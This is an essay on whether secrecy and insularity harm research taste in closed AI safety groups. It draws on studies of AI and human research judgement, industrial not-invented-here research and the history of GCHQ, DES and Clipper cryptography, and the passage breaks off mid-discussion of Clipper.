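# Insularity, groupthink and research taste in closed AI safety research groups

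## Research taste, calibration and what makes a group closed

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some alignment groups keep their results private, either because an insight into steering a powerful AI system might also help someone build one sooner, or because their employer has products to protect.

A closed group, here, is one whose work outsiders mostly cannot see or criticise, whether because of a rule or only out of habit. Being closed harms outsiders, who cannot build on work they never see, and it may also harm the group. Researchers have to choose what to work on long before anyone knows whether the work will succeed, and other people's objections are one of the few ways to find out early that a choice was bad. A group that doesn't hear those objections may get worse at choosing. This worry is older than AI safety. Company laboratories,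 codebreakers and intelligence agencies have also been closed, and they have left a longer record than AI safety groups have.

### Taste and calibration

Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. The machine learning researcher Chris Olah uses the term roughly to mean the ability to choose good problems (*Research Taste Exercises*, 2021). *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also includes designing experiments and interpreting their results. This broader definition covers decisions on very different time scales. The flaws in a badly designed experiment usually become clear within days, but a badly chosen research agenda (a programme of related problems that a group commits to for months or years) can appear to be going well for most of that time.

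Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. Suppose a laboratory director gives each of ten projects a 70% chance of success. If about seven succeed, the director was well calibrated. If only three do, the director was overconfident, even if those three were the best projects anyone could have picked.

A researcher can have either calibration or taste without the other. Someone who knows that one in five projects in her field succeeds, and so gives every proposal a 20% chance, will be well calibrated but have no taste, because she cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one. Someone else might have the taste to rank every proposal correctly but be poorly calibrated, expecting all of them to succeed. A closed group could lose either ability, though lost calibration is easier to detect if someone recorded the forecasts.

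Researchers can now measure the short-range part of taste fairly well. Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight problems in AI development to 20 AI models and 24 human experts. The contestants proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The score depended on how much computing time a contestant needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37). But Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give results quickly, and they supplied the problems, so the test doesn't measure how well contestants choose problems, which is where closed groups supposedly go wrong.

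### Secrecy, insularity and homogeneity

People who worry about closed groups often conflate secrecy, insularity and homogeneity. A group is secretive if outsiders cannot see its work, insular if its members take ideas and criticism mainly from each other, and homogeneous if its members think alike. Any one of these can occur without the other two.

A company laboratory that reads other groups' research but publishes none of its own is secretive without being insular, and in some models such a group does very well. Nautilus' *The Public Cost of Private Science* describes work by the philosopher of science Jingyi Wu, who simulated a community in which one subgroup keeps its data private while learning from everyone else's. The private subgroup tends to learn better and faster than the scientists who share, partly because it has more information. The result shows that a secretive group can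 still be well informed. But Wu's simulated scientists don't criticize each other's experiments, so the model doesn't show how a lack of critics affects a group that has plenty of information.

The usual complaint about AI safety as a field is that it is insular even without formal secrecy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who post much of their work openly but share funders, offices and often homes, in a few buildings around San Francisco and London, so that "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's drive for agreement overriding its appraisal of alternatives. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding ordinary machine learning venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk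 to already worked with them. The article also notes that people who know each other can skip the vetting, and that conferences take at least three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in this field. Transformer has a conflict of interest, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of the researchers the article describes. The article's evidence consists of interviews and examples, which support the claim that the circle is tight more strongly than the claim that it chooses badly.

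Homogeneity can come from hiring or from years of talking to the same people, and it is harder to see from outside than one might expect. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers from two hubs of the field, the MATS training programme and the Constellation research centre, score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Before any discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. People in a close community can evidently share a worldview and still disagree about most concrete choices. However, all the proposals were for empirical safety projects and addressed questions that Baig and colleagues had either taken from one AI company's fellowship programme or written themselves. The researchers did not have to say whether that whole family of projects deserved the effort, so the study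 would not detect even near-total agreement on that question.

### How closure could spoil taste

The suspected mechanism starts with how people acquire taste. Olah points out that it often takes months to find out whether a research idea was good, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of real feedback a year. His exercises provide quicker but noisier feedback. They include asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas, watching what happens when someone else tries one's idea, and working out why a neighbouring school of researchers prefers different problems. Nearly all of them depend on other people, and Olah warns that collaborators and advisers have probably already shaped a researcher's taste.

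Feedback on a group's choice of research direction can come from experiments, users, rivals and critics. Closure affects these sources to different degrees. Experiments can still fail in a closed group, but there are no users if the group releases nothing. Rivals can still publish something better, but the group learns from it only if it reads their papers and they happen to be working on the same problem. Critics cannot object to work they haven't seen, and if the group is insular, it wouldn't benefit from their objections anyway.

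A closed group can check its judgment only against experiments and the opinions of colleagues. Where experiments are quick and decisive, that may be enough. Where they are slow or ambiguous, the group has to rely mostly on colleagues, who learned their taste in the same place. A mistake they all share goes uncorrected, and the next project builds on it. People who think the direction is wrong leave or never apply. Agreement within the group then rises whether or not the direction is right, and members naturally take that agreement as evidence that it is. On this account, calibration worsens first, as members grow more confident without becoming more accurate, and their research taste worsens later.

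Parts of this chain have some support. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists exploring an artificial world made of patches of regular structure in a background of noise. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network. The scientists could judge a theory only against data already collected, but Louis and Dubova could compare it with the true structure of the world. The scientists overrated their theories throughout, and the gap between how good a theory seemed and how good it was grew steeply with the complexity of the problem. Copying the theories that looked most successful widened the gap. Stronger copying also improved a community's worst theories (a correlation of 0.36) and worsened its best ones (−0.57), with hardly any effect on the average. This is a bad result for a field that hopes for one or two great successes and can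 tolerate many failures.

The simulation is evidence about homogeneity more than secrecy, because its scientists shared data freely and were not in a closed group. They overrated their theories even when they never copied anyone, so closure could at most worsen an existing fault.

Experts in an open field also struggle to predict which research ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed 25 researchers in natural language processing pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. Even the best expert on each topic, picked out afterwards, reached only 60%. The experts also showed little consensus. They agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people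 tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. With only 45 pairs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds, so the experts may have some skill that the study didn't detect. Still, anyone who claims that closure ruins research taste should be clear that the taste of open communities sets a low bar.

Baig and colleagues studied how discussion changes researchers' judgements of project proposals. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, split into two pairs to discuss their differences, and then revised their scores. Agreement between the two pairs went from 53% to 49% across all judgements. Among judgements the researchers marked as strongly confident, it rose from 59% to 68%, but on only 65 comparisons. Some of the discussion fixed plain errors, since in 17% of the disagreements one researcher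 had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and in those cases discussion can lead researchers to agree on a wrong answer. No one ran the projects, so it is unknown whether the answers they agreed on were correct.

### The case for seclusion

The opposing hypothesis is that early criticism often kills good ideas, and that a group with an unusual idea needs protection from fashion. Nate Soares argued this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematical foundations of alignment, when it decided to keep most of its results internal. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) observes that early-stage science has often come from solitary or geographically isolated people. He guesses that isolation lets them find a new way of dividing up a subject without constantly translating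 it into everyone else's language. Researchers who don't have to justify their intuitions to a wide audience also have more time to follow them. MIRI's staff worried that an idea about alignment might turn out to help capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, so they shied away from having such ideas at all. They reported thinking more freely in rooms where everyone had agreed to keep what was said private.

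They may well have been, but a room without critics would feel freer whether it contained better thinking or merely fewer objections, and we can't tell from the reports which it was. Soares's historical example is Michael Faraday, who worked for years from intuitions about electromagnetism that he could not formalise and that James Clerk Maxwell later put into equations. Faraday is a good example of intuition running ahead of proof but a weaker one for seclusion, because he spent those years in a laboratory, where he could test an idea with a coil and a magnet and find out the same afternoon that it was wrong.

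Olah quotes the machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy, who felt that most of his errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that everybody had called most of his best work useless. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because plenty of people must have ignored their mentors and failed, and those people are seldom asked for advice.

Philosophers of science have found a more general version of the argument in computer models. When every simulated scientist hears from every other, a run of misleading early results can turn the whole community against the better theory. Communities with fewer connections settle on the right theory more often, though they take longer. The community benefits because its members keep pursuing several theories. This doesn't show that any one isolated group has good judgement, since that group may be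 pursuing the wrong theory, and the community benefits from the group's work only if the group eventually reports what it found. Both hypotheses could therefore be true. Seclusion might make it more likely that somebody keeps working on a neglected good idea, while making that person less able to tell whether the idea is good.

### Why the question is hard to test

Ambitious research agendas are few, and most of them fail. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten succeeds in the open and that closure halves the chance of success to one in twenty, which would be a disastrous effect. The chance that ten closed groups all fail would then be about 60%, compared with about 35% if closure did no damage. Ten failures out of ten would therefore be weak evidence that closure hurts, and the history of AI safety does not contain ten clean cases.

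No one has seen the same research agenda pursued both openly and in secret. Even before they close, closed groups tend to hold unpopular views and pick harder problems, and either could explain a failure that an observer attributes to secrecy. Much of what outsiders know about these groups also comes from leaders defending a policy or from members who left unhappy.

Even within one group, judging research taste properly would mean running the projects the group turned down. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, did this with AI models. Each model proposed five small experiments based on a recent paper and ranked them, and a separate agent then attempted all 415 proposals, including those ranked last. The models' first choices beat a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they beat the experiment each model had written down first. Each experiment needed at most 45 minutes on a single chip, but nobody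 will spend several years on a rejected research agenda to find out whether rejecting it was a mistake.

The evidence therefore has to come from cases. To compare them, we can ask who could criticise the work and whether the group would have heard them, how quickly results could show that a choice was wrong, and how the group chose its members. These questions follow from the feedback account of taste, which implies that a group with no outside critics may do fine if its experiments are fast, and a group with slow experiments may do fine if its members disagree.

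The fourth question is who judged the outcome, which is difficult in alignment research because much of the work concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. Baig and colleagues had no results to score judgements against, so they scored them by agreement with experienced researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider community as the standard and measures an AI model's taste by how closely the model's proposals match what human researchers went on to pursue. A lone group that was right about a neglected problem would score badly on such a measure. If the group judges its own work instead, it relies on the same taste that is in question. MIRI acknowledged this problem when Soares wrote that both outsiders and insiders would, for the moment, have to recognise its progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations.

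## Long-lived teams in industrial laboratories

Not-invented-here syndrome is a stable team's tendency to undervalue knowledge from outside. Engineers had this name for insularity long before anyone measured it. According to laboratory folklore, people who have worked together for years come to believe that they have a monopoly on their specialty and that competitors are too far behind to produce anything useful. Such a team is free to talk to outsiders, so its insularity is only a habit, and researchers can look for it by comparing older teams with newer ones.

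### Fifty teams at one site

*An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) tested the folklore at the research site of a large American corporation. The study appeared in a journal in 1982 and became the standard reference on the subject. The site was separate from the rest of the company and had 345 engineers and scientists, each on one of 61 project teams. Fifty of the teams supplied complete data. *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980) reanalysed the same data later that year and mentions fibre forming, urethane and yarn technology among the site's long-running subjects.

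In this study, a team's tenure is the average time its current members have spent on the project, which can be much shorter than the project's life. Katz mentions an electronics company that had been developing a flat television tube for over 25 years with a team whose members had worked on it for an average of 2.3 years. Team tenure at the research site ranged from a few months to almost 13 years, with a mean of 3.4 years.

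Katz and Allen measured contact by asking every professional, on one random day a week for 15 weeks, to list the people they had talked to about work that day, inside or outside the site. The response rate was 93%. The company had no objective measure of performance that worked across projects, so Katz and Allen asked the seven department managers and two laboratory directors to rate every project they knew well on a seven-point scale. An average of 4.7 managers rated each project, and they largely agreed.

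| Average tenure of team | Mean rating (10 teams each) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 | 0.70 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 | 0.59 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 | 0.52 |

Teams' ratings rise after about the first year, stay level until about the fifth, and then drop by roughly 0.8 points, slightly more than the typical spread among teams of similar tenure. None of the ten teams with the longest tenure scored above the site's average. Three earlier studies also found a rise and then a fall, but they put the peak at 16 months, about four years, and three to four years. The evidence for this general pattern is therefore stronger than the evidence for breaking up a team at any particular time.

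### The fitted curve

Katz and Allen summarised the pattern with a formula in which Y is the performance rating and X is average tenure in years:

Y = 4.89 · X^0.27 · e^(−0.10X)

The factor 4.89 · X^0.27 represents team-building. As people learn what their colleagues can do and how the technology works, performance improves quickly at first and then more slowly. Each doubling of tenure raises this factor by about 21%. The factor e^(−0.10X) represents decay and shrinks by about 10% every year. Team-building outweighs decay in a new team, which doubles its tenure in months, but not in an old team, which needs years to do so. The two effects balance where 0.27/X = 0.10, at X = 2.7 years. The formula gives a rating of about 4.4 at one year, 4.9 at the peak and 3.9 at eight years.

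Katz and Allen suggested that the decay might come from not-invented-here syndrome, and that better management could bring a team closer to the team-building curve. The formula can't support that much, because taken literally, team-building alone would give a four-year-old team a rating above 7, the top of the scale. The two factors are a reasonable way to explain why performance might rise and then fall, but the data don't show how well an old team would do if it stayed in touch with the outside world.

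The fit also looks better than it is because Katz and Allen first smoothed the data with a moving average. This replaced each team's rating with the average for teams of similar tenure, which removed most of the differences between teams that tenure does not explain. The curve accounts for over 80% of the variance in the smoothed data (R = 0.91). When Katz fitted a simple curve with one peak to the original ratings, R was only 0.29, so tenure accounted for about 8% of the variance. Old teams did worse on average, but tenure alone was a poor predictor of any one team's performance.

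The first paper reported that teams did best when their members' tenures varied by about three years, which seemed to favour gradual turnover. In the reanalysis, Katz found that this pattern probably arose because teams with longer average tenure also had more varied tenures. Once he allowed for average tenure, no clear relationship remained. The study gives some reason to keep average tenure down, but it doesn't show whether to replace people one at a time or all at once.

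### Whom the old teams stopped talking to

Among the 30 teams with an average tenure of at least 2.5 years, Katz and Allen found that longer-tenured teams talked less to outside professionals, such as people at universities, consulting firms and professional societies (r = −0.32), which is consistent with the folklore. Members of these teams also talked less to each other (r = −0.39). Katz and Allen had expected them to talk more, because they thought old teams would become more cohesive. They suggest that members had specialised in separate parts of the problem, or had settled into routines that needed little discussion.

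The old teams seem to have had less criticism from inside as well as outside. Their members talked less to each other, which is hardly a sign of cohesion, so this is not quite groupthink in Janis's sense. Katz thought the members had probably come to share the same beliefs anyway, and that such teams might also recruit people who already fitted in, but he measured neither.

How much engineers talked to others depended more on how long-lived their team was than on their own time on the project. On newer teams, engineers who had spent over five years on a project talked to others about as much as their newer colleagues did. On long-lived teams, even relative newcomers talked as little as the veterans. Katz and Allen hoped that new members would keep a team from becoming insular, but this finding makes that less likely when a single newcomer joins a group of veterans.

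Longer tenure went with lower performance ratings in research teams (r = −0.62), in development teams, which turned known ideas into new products (−0.39), and in technical service teams, which improved existing products (−0.44). The lost contacts that mattered seem to have varied with the type of work. For development teams, they were contacts in the company's marketing and manufacturing divisions. When Katz and Allen controlled for contact with other divisions, the correlation for development teams shrank from −0.39 to −0.20. Controlling for contact with outside professionals did not have this effect.

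Katz's explanation is that development problems are local. Two companies may face the same problem but define it in terms of their own equipment, customers and priorities, so their engineers have trouble using each other's advice. A research problem means much the same thing everywhere, so every member of a research team can benefit from talking to outsiders directly.

Development teams still need outside ideas, and they tend to get them through gatekeepers, team members who keep up with outside work and translate it into terms their colleagues can use. None of the five development teams with an average tenure of five years or more had a gatekeeper. Katz could not tell whether those teams had never had one or whether the role had stopped working once members talked less. He also did not know whether a long-lived team would listen to a gatekeeper sent in by management. Five teams are very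 little evidence, but the idea of a gatekeeper is useful for thinking about closed groups. A group may not need all its members to talk to outsiders if one or two do so and the others take them seriously.

Research teams are the closest match to a group choosing a research agenda, but there is the least data on them. Only six had an average tenure of 2.5 years or more. Among those six, contact with outside professionals fell with tenure (r = −0.51), but with so few teams this could easily be chance. Katz and Allen also had too few cases to test whether the lost contact explained the lower ratings.

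### Other explanations for the decline

The decline doesn't seem to result simply from old teams having older engineers with outdated skills. Katz found that team tenure still predicted performance after he controlled for members' age and their years with the company, while neither of those predicted performance once he controlled for team tenure. The old teams don't seem to have ended up with weaker engineers either. Over the next five years, the company promoted people from old and middle-aged teams into management at similar rates. When it introduced a separate ladder for technical staff, it promoted 19% of engineers from the old teams and 12% from the middle-aged ones. Members of old teams also reported that the techniques they needed were changing as fast as everyone else's.

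The ratings are a weaker point. The managers worked for the same company as the teams, and their criteria included schedule, budget, innovativeness and cooperation with other parts of the organisation. They did not know the purpose of the study and could not easily pick out the old teams, which rules out the most obvious bias. But because cooperation counted towards the rating, a development team that rarely talked to marketing may have lost points for that alone. A team that delivered a product nobody needed, on time and under budget, could have scored well. The ratings therefore mostly measure how well teams carried out their projects, and only a little of their research taste.

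Katz also compared different teams at one moment rather than following each team as it aged. Perhaps successful projects finish and release their members, while failing ones continue with the same people. Long tenure would then result from a project's failure, and lost contact might too. Katz could not control for project phase, so this explanation remains possible.

Patent records show a similar habit on a larger scale. Agrawal, Cockburn and Rosell (2010), in *Not Invented Here?*, studied 72 highly innovative places in North America, including 12 "company towns" where one large firm dominated invention. Inventors at large firms in those towns cited their own firm's earlier patents more than expected given the mix of inventions in their field and area, and they tended to build on the same inventions year after year. They were insular even though patents are public. Small firms in the same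 towns drew on as wide a range of earlier work as small firms elsewhere, so living in a company town was not enough to make inventors insular. Insularity may also have required an employer with enough ideas of its own to build on. It seems to have done little harm, since the large firms' inventions had only modestly less impact than those produced elsewhere.

### Rejecting rivals' ideas

Katz and Allen counted conversations but did not record any team turning down a good idea. A case from the VDMA, a German engineering association, comes closer to showing this. The VDMA posted six technical problems that its member companies had not solved to outside experts, who sent in nearly 20 proposals for each. *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and colleagues, 2019) reports that many of the proposals were feasible, but that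 the companies adopted none of them and their developers insisted on finding their own solutions.

More recent work treats the syndrome as an attitude that individuals hold, whether or not they belong to an old team. Hannen and colleagues take their definition from a 2015 review by David Antons and Frank Piller, who describe a negative attitude towards knowledge from another field, organisation or place. In that account, the attitude serves a purpose for the person who holds it. It may protect an engineer's pride in her expertise or the standing of her whole group, as when combustion engineers at a carmaker dismiss work on electric motors. It can also spare people the trouble of revising their beliefs.

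If pride makes people resist outside knowledge, they should resist it most when it comes from those they compare themselves with. *In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome* (Hussinger and Wastyn, 2011) found some evidence for this in a survey of 905 German manufacturers. Ninety reported that internal resistance had delayed, stopped or prevented an innovation project between 2000 and 2002. Firms that used outside knowledge in general were not significantly more likely to report resistance, nor were those that learned from suppliers, customers or universities. Firms that used competitors' knowledge were 35% more likely to report it, but this effect appeared only among the most profitable third.

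The survey covered whole companies, so Hussinger and Wastyn could not see which projects employees had resisted, or whether those projects used a competitor's knowledge. If the result holds, it is a problem for any group with a proud record, because its members are least willing to learn from its closest rivals, who are the people most likely to understand its mistakes.

### When managers prefer outsiders

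*Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (Menon and Pfeffer, 2003) describes the opposite bias, in which managers undervalued ideas because they came from inside their own company. Fresh Choice, a chain of salad restaurants, admired a small rival called Zoopa and copied its food, design and service. In 1997 Fresh Choice bought Zoopa, partly for its ideas. Its executives then lost interest in those ideas and began to criticise Zoopa's managers, and within three months all three of Zoopa's general managers had left.

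In the mid-1990s, scientists at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory began building a web service that could print, summarise and translate documents. Xerox had cut off the funding by 1999. Yet when an outside company called Impresse offered a similar service, Xerox sent two managers to consider partnering with the company or buying it.

Menon and Pfeffer give two reasons why managers may prefer ideas from outside their firm. Praising a colleague's idea helps a rival for promotion, while borrowing from another firm makes a manager look enterprising. Managers also see every flaw in an internal project but only the finished version of an external one. To test the first reason, Menon and Pfeffer asked 110 business students to award bonuses of up to $100 to two imaginary hotel managers with similar results. The manager who had copied a service from another hotel in the same chain received $42 on average,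 and the one who had copied from a competitor received $57. The exercise was hypothetical, and Menon and Pfeffer call their research exploratory because it rests mainly on two companies.

These findings seem to contradict Hussinger and Wastyn's, but the people involved may have had different incentives. An executive who brings in a rival's product gets credit for it, while the engineer who was working on the same problem looks as if she has failed. Neither study tested this explanation.

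Admiring outsiders does little for research taste. Xerox became interested only after other people had taken the risk and shown that there was a market, when seeing the idea's value no longer took much taste. The bias against colleagues' ideas may matter more to a closed group, because such a group depends on its own members for criticism. In *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006) found that people expected to lose more status by using an internal rival's knowledge than an outside rival's, and therefore valued it less. The effect weakened when people had first had a chance to affirm their own worth.

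### What companies have tried

Companies use many remedies, but few researchers have tested them. Hannen and colleagues interviewed 32 research and development professionals, who all remembered a case of the syndrome harming their organisation, and compiled a list of 13 countermeasures. All 32 mentioned holding more meetings with outside partners. Fourteen mentioned having someone from outside the project critique it, and nine mentioned rotating staff between teams, the remedy suggested by Katz and Allen's results.

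Hannen and colleagues then surveyed 565 professionals about a recent project with an outside partner. Those with a lower opinion of the partner's information used less of it (r = −0.37) and rated the project as less successful (r = −0.28). The link between low opinion and low use was weaker among people who said they had tried to see the project from the partner's point of view. Hannen and colleagues conclude that this habit, which people can learn, counteracts the bias even if the underlying attitude doesn't change.

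However, they measured the syndrome by asking respondents whether the partner's information was relevant, trustworthy, convincing and so on. A respondent whose partner really was incompetent would have answered no, ignored the advice and quite possibly seen the project fail, and the researchers would have counted that respondent as biased.

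## Secret and public cryptography compared

In cryptography, a secret community and an open one worked on the same problems. This is about as close as history comes to a controlled comparison of closed and open research. The secret community included the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), whose security arm, CESG, provided codes for the government and armed forces. The open community, in universities and companies, developed alongside them from the 1970s. Katz and Allen had to rely on managers' ratings to judge engineering teams. But anyone who has a cipher can try to break it, so outsiders can sometimes judge a secret group's work.

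### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In traditional encryption, the sender and receiver share a secret key, which someone has to deliver safely beforehand. By the 1960s the armed forces used so many keys that managing them had become a serious burden. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis recalls that everyone at CESG, himself included, thought secure communication without some shared secret was obviously impossible. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls. In the proposed scheme, the receiver would add random noise to the line and then subtract it, since he knew what he had added. An eavesdropper would hear the noise but could not remove it.

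In 1970 Ellis proved that a similar method could, in principle, work for written messages. His proof used three enormous look-up tables, which an eavesdropper may also have. The receiver picks a secret random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender. The sender looks up x together with the message in the second table and sends back the result, z. The receiver looks up z together with k in the third table, which gives the message. If the first two tables are random enough, nobody can work out the message without k. But nobody could build the tables, so GCHQ needed formulas that behaved like them.

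According to Clifford Cocks's *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (2008), GCHQ's chief mathematician admired Ellis's ingenuity and saw no objection to his idea in principle, but could not think of a way to implement it and was unsure how to use it. Several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful. Cocks then solved the problem in one evening, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says that it helped to be new, because he had not realised how many people had already failed. He had also been studying number theory, and his mentor had described the problem to him in mathematical terms. Newcomers to the old engineering teams soon behaved like the veterans, but Cocks solved the problem before he had been at GCHQ long enough to come to see it as hopeless.

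Cocks (1973) proposed in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* that the receiver choose two large prime numbers, P and Q, and announce only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. Suppose P = 5 and Q = 7, so N = 35, and the message is 2. Dividing 2^35 by 35 leaves 18, which the sender transmits. To decrypt 18, the receiver uses P and Q to work out two further powers, here 5 and 3. Dividing 18^5 by 7 leaves 2, as does dividing 18^3 by 5. The message must therefore leave 2 when divided by either prime, and 2 is the only number below 35 that does. An eavesdropper who could split N into its two primes could also decrypt the message, but splitting N is very hard when the primes are large. The RSA system, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed at MIT in 1977, differs mainly in letting the receiver choose the power to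 which the sender raises the message.

Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson took up the problem next. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes one method, and he thought of a simpler one later that year. In the simpler method, two people agree publicly on a number x. One picks a secret number a and sends x^a, and the other picks a secret number b and sends x^b. Both can then calculate x^(ab) and use it as a key. They work with remainders, as in Cocks's method, so that an eavesdropper cannot easily recover a or b. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the same method in 1976.

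| Idea | Inside GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| Encryption using a product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key by exchanging powers | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| Encryption using the knapsack problem | Not found | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 |

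GCHQ was therefore two to six years ahead on three of the four ideas. The fourth relies on the difficulty of working out which numbers in a list add up to a given total. It turned out to be a weak basis for encryption, and Shamir published an attack on it in 1982.

### Why GCHQ made little use of its discovery

GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with allied agencies but did not use it, mainly because of cost. Ellis had wanted to save money on keys, and Cocks says his colleagues considered the scheme very seriously and concluded, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. But he thought that special hardware could run fast enough for telegraph traffic and that GCHQ could build a working system with existing technology. GCHQ was also concerned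 about authentication, meaning how a receiver can be sure who sent a message.

Williamson's larger worry was whether the method was safe at all. Nearly two years after thinking of it, he wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory", because he could not prove that breaking his scheme would take a certain amount of work. He described a shortcut that seemed too good to be true and said he would be grateful if anyone could find a flaw in it. Published research on the complexity of calculations bore directly on his question, but he regretted lacking the background to understand it. Diffie and Hellman could not prove their version secure either, but once they published it, anyone could try to break it.

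The decision looks reasonable given GCHQ's own needs. Commercial products using public-key cryptography appeared only around 1985. According to cryptographer Bruce Schneier's newsletter Crypto-Gram (1998), the first military device to use it, the STU-III telephone, also dates from the mid-1980s. Open researchers could not make computers cheaper, but they developed the subject while they waited. According to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman also introduced digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message, and their ideas now underlie most everyday security on the internet. Ellis's history of the work at CESG does not mention signatures.

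GCHQ failed to see how much the invention would matter to other people. Cocks says he had no idea how significant it would be, because hardly anyone outside governments used cryptography professionally. He found out by chance that the MIT group had rediscovered his method, when he read about it in *Scientific American* over lunch. Ellis met Diffie in 1982 and, according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, told him "you did more with it than we did". GCHQ did not publish its account until 1997.

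### The strength of DES

With the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a closed team did much better at design. A team at IBM designed the cipher around 1974 with technical advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. The government published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. Don Coppersmith explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), after other people had discovered the attack that the team had been guarding against.

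DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round combines half of the message with bits of the key and passes the result through eight look-up tables called S-boxes. An attacker who knows the message but not the key soon loses track of the intermediate values. Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by tracking two messages that differ in a known way. DES adds the same key bits to both, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. Certain differences then pass through the S-boxes more predictably than they should. For one input difference to the first S-box, for example, 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread would give two. An attacker can chain these likely steps, encrypt huge numbers of message pairs, and deduce bits of the key when a pair seems to have followed the expected path.

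IBM's team knew this technique by 1974 and called it the "T attack". The team therefore allowed no output difference to occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, and arranged the S-boxes so that any difference would spread to many of them. The best pattern it left for an attacker uses three S-boxes in every second round and succeeds with a probability of

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 1/234.

The attacker needs the pattern to hold for 12 rounds, so it has to succeed six times in a row. This happens about once in 1.6 × 10^14 attempts. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir estimated that their published attack needed about that many messages, all encrypted on a machine that held the victim's key. Coppersmith considered this infeasible.

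Open researchers took about 15 years to catch up. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas in 1988 to attack FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers by Biham and Shamir followed. IBM had kept quiet after talks with the NSA because the technique worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if IBM had published it. In the meantime, many people suspected that the unexplained S-boxes hid a trap door for the government. Coppersmith had worked on DES and wanted to dispel that suspicion, but there is also independent evidence of its strength. Biham and Shamir had no part in the design, and their figures show how difficult it made their attack.

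IBM's team also missed linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui had developed shortly before Coppersmith wrote. This attack exploits sums of message bits that match sums of encrypted bits slightly too often or too rarely. It needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the text. The designers had checked that no single output bit of an S-box was too close to a sum of input bits, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, they had not checked combinations of output bits. Doing so would have made DES stronger. He judged that trying every possible key was still much easier than Matsui's attack, so the omission did little practical harm. Open researchers had overlooked linear cryptanalysis for just as long, although the full cipher had been public since the 1970s.

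### The Clipper chip

The NSA's design for the Clipper chip stood up less well. In 1992 AT&T announced a device to encrypt phone calls with DES, and the US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the cryptographer Matt Blaze recalls that the NSA then "hurriedly" drew up an alternative, which the government announced in April 1993. Clipper encrypted calls with a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack, and the government would hold a spare key to every chip.

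Each call began with a 128-bit packet that helped the police decrypt the call. The packet contained the sending chip's 32-bit serial number, an encrypted copy of the call's 80-bit key and a 16-bit checksum for testing whether the rest of the packet was genuine. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a packet with a valid checksum. It could not check the serial number or the encrypted key directly, so only the checksum prevented people from sending a false packet.

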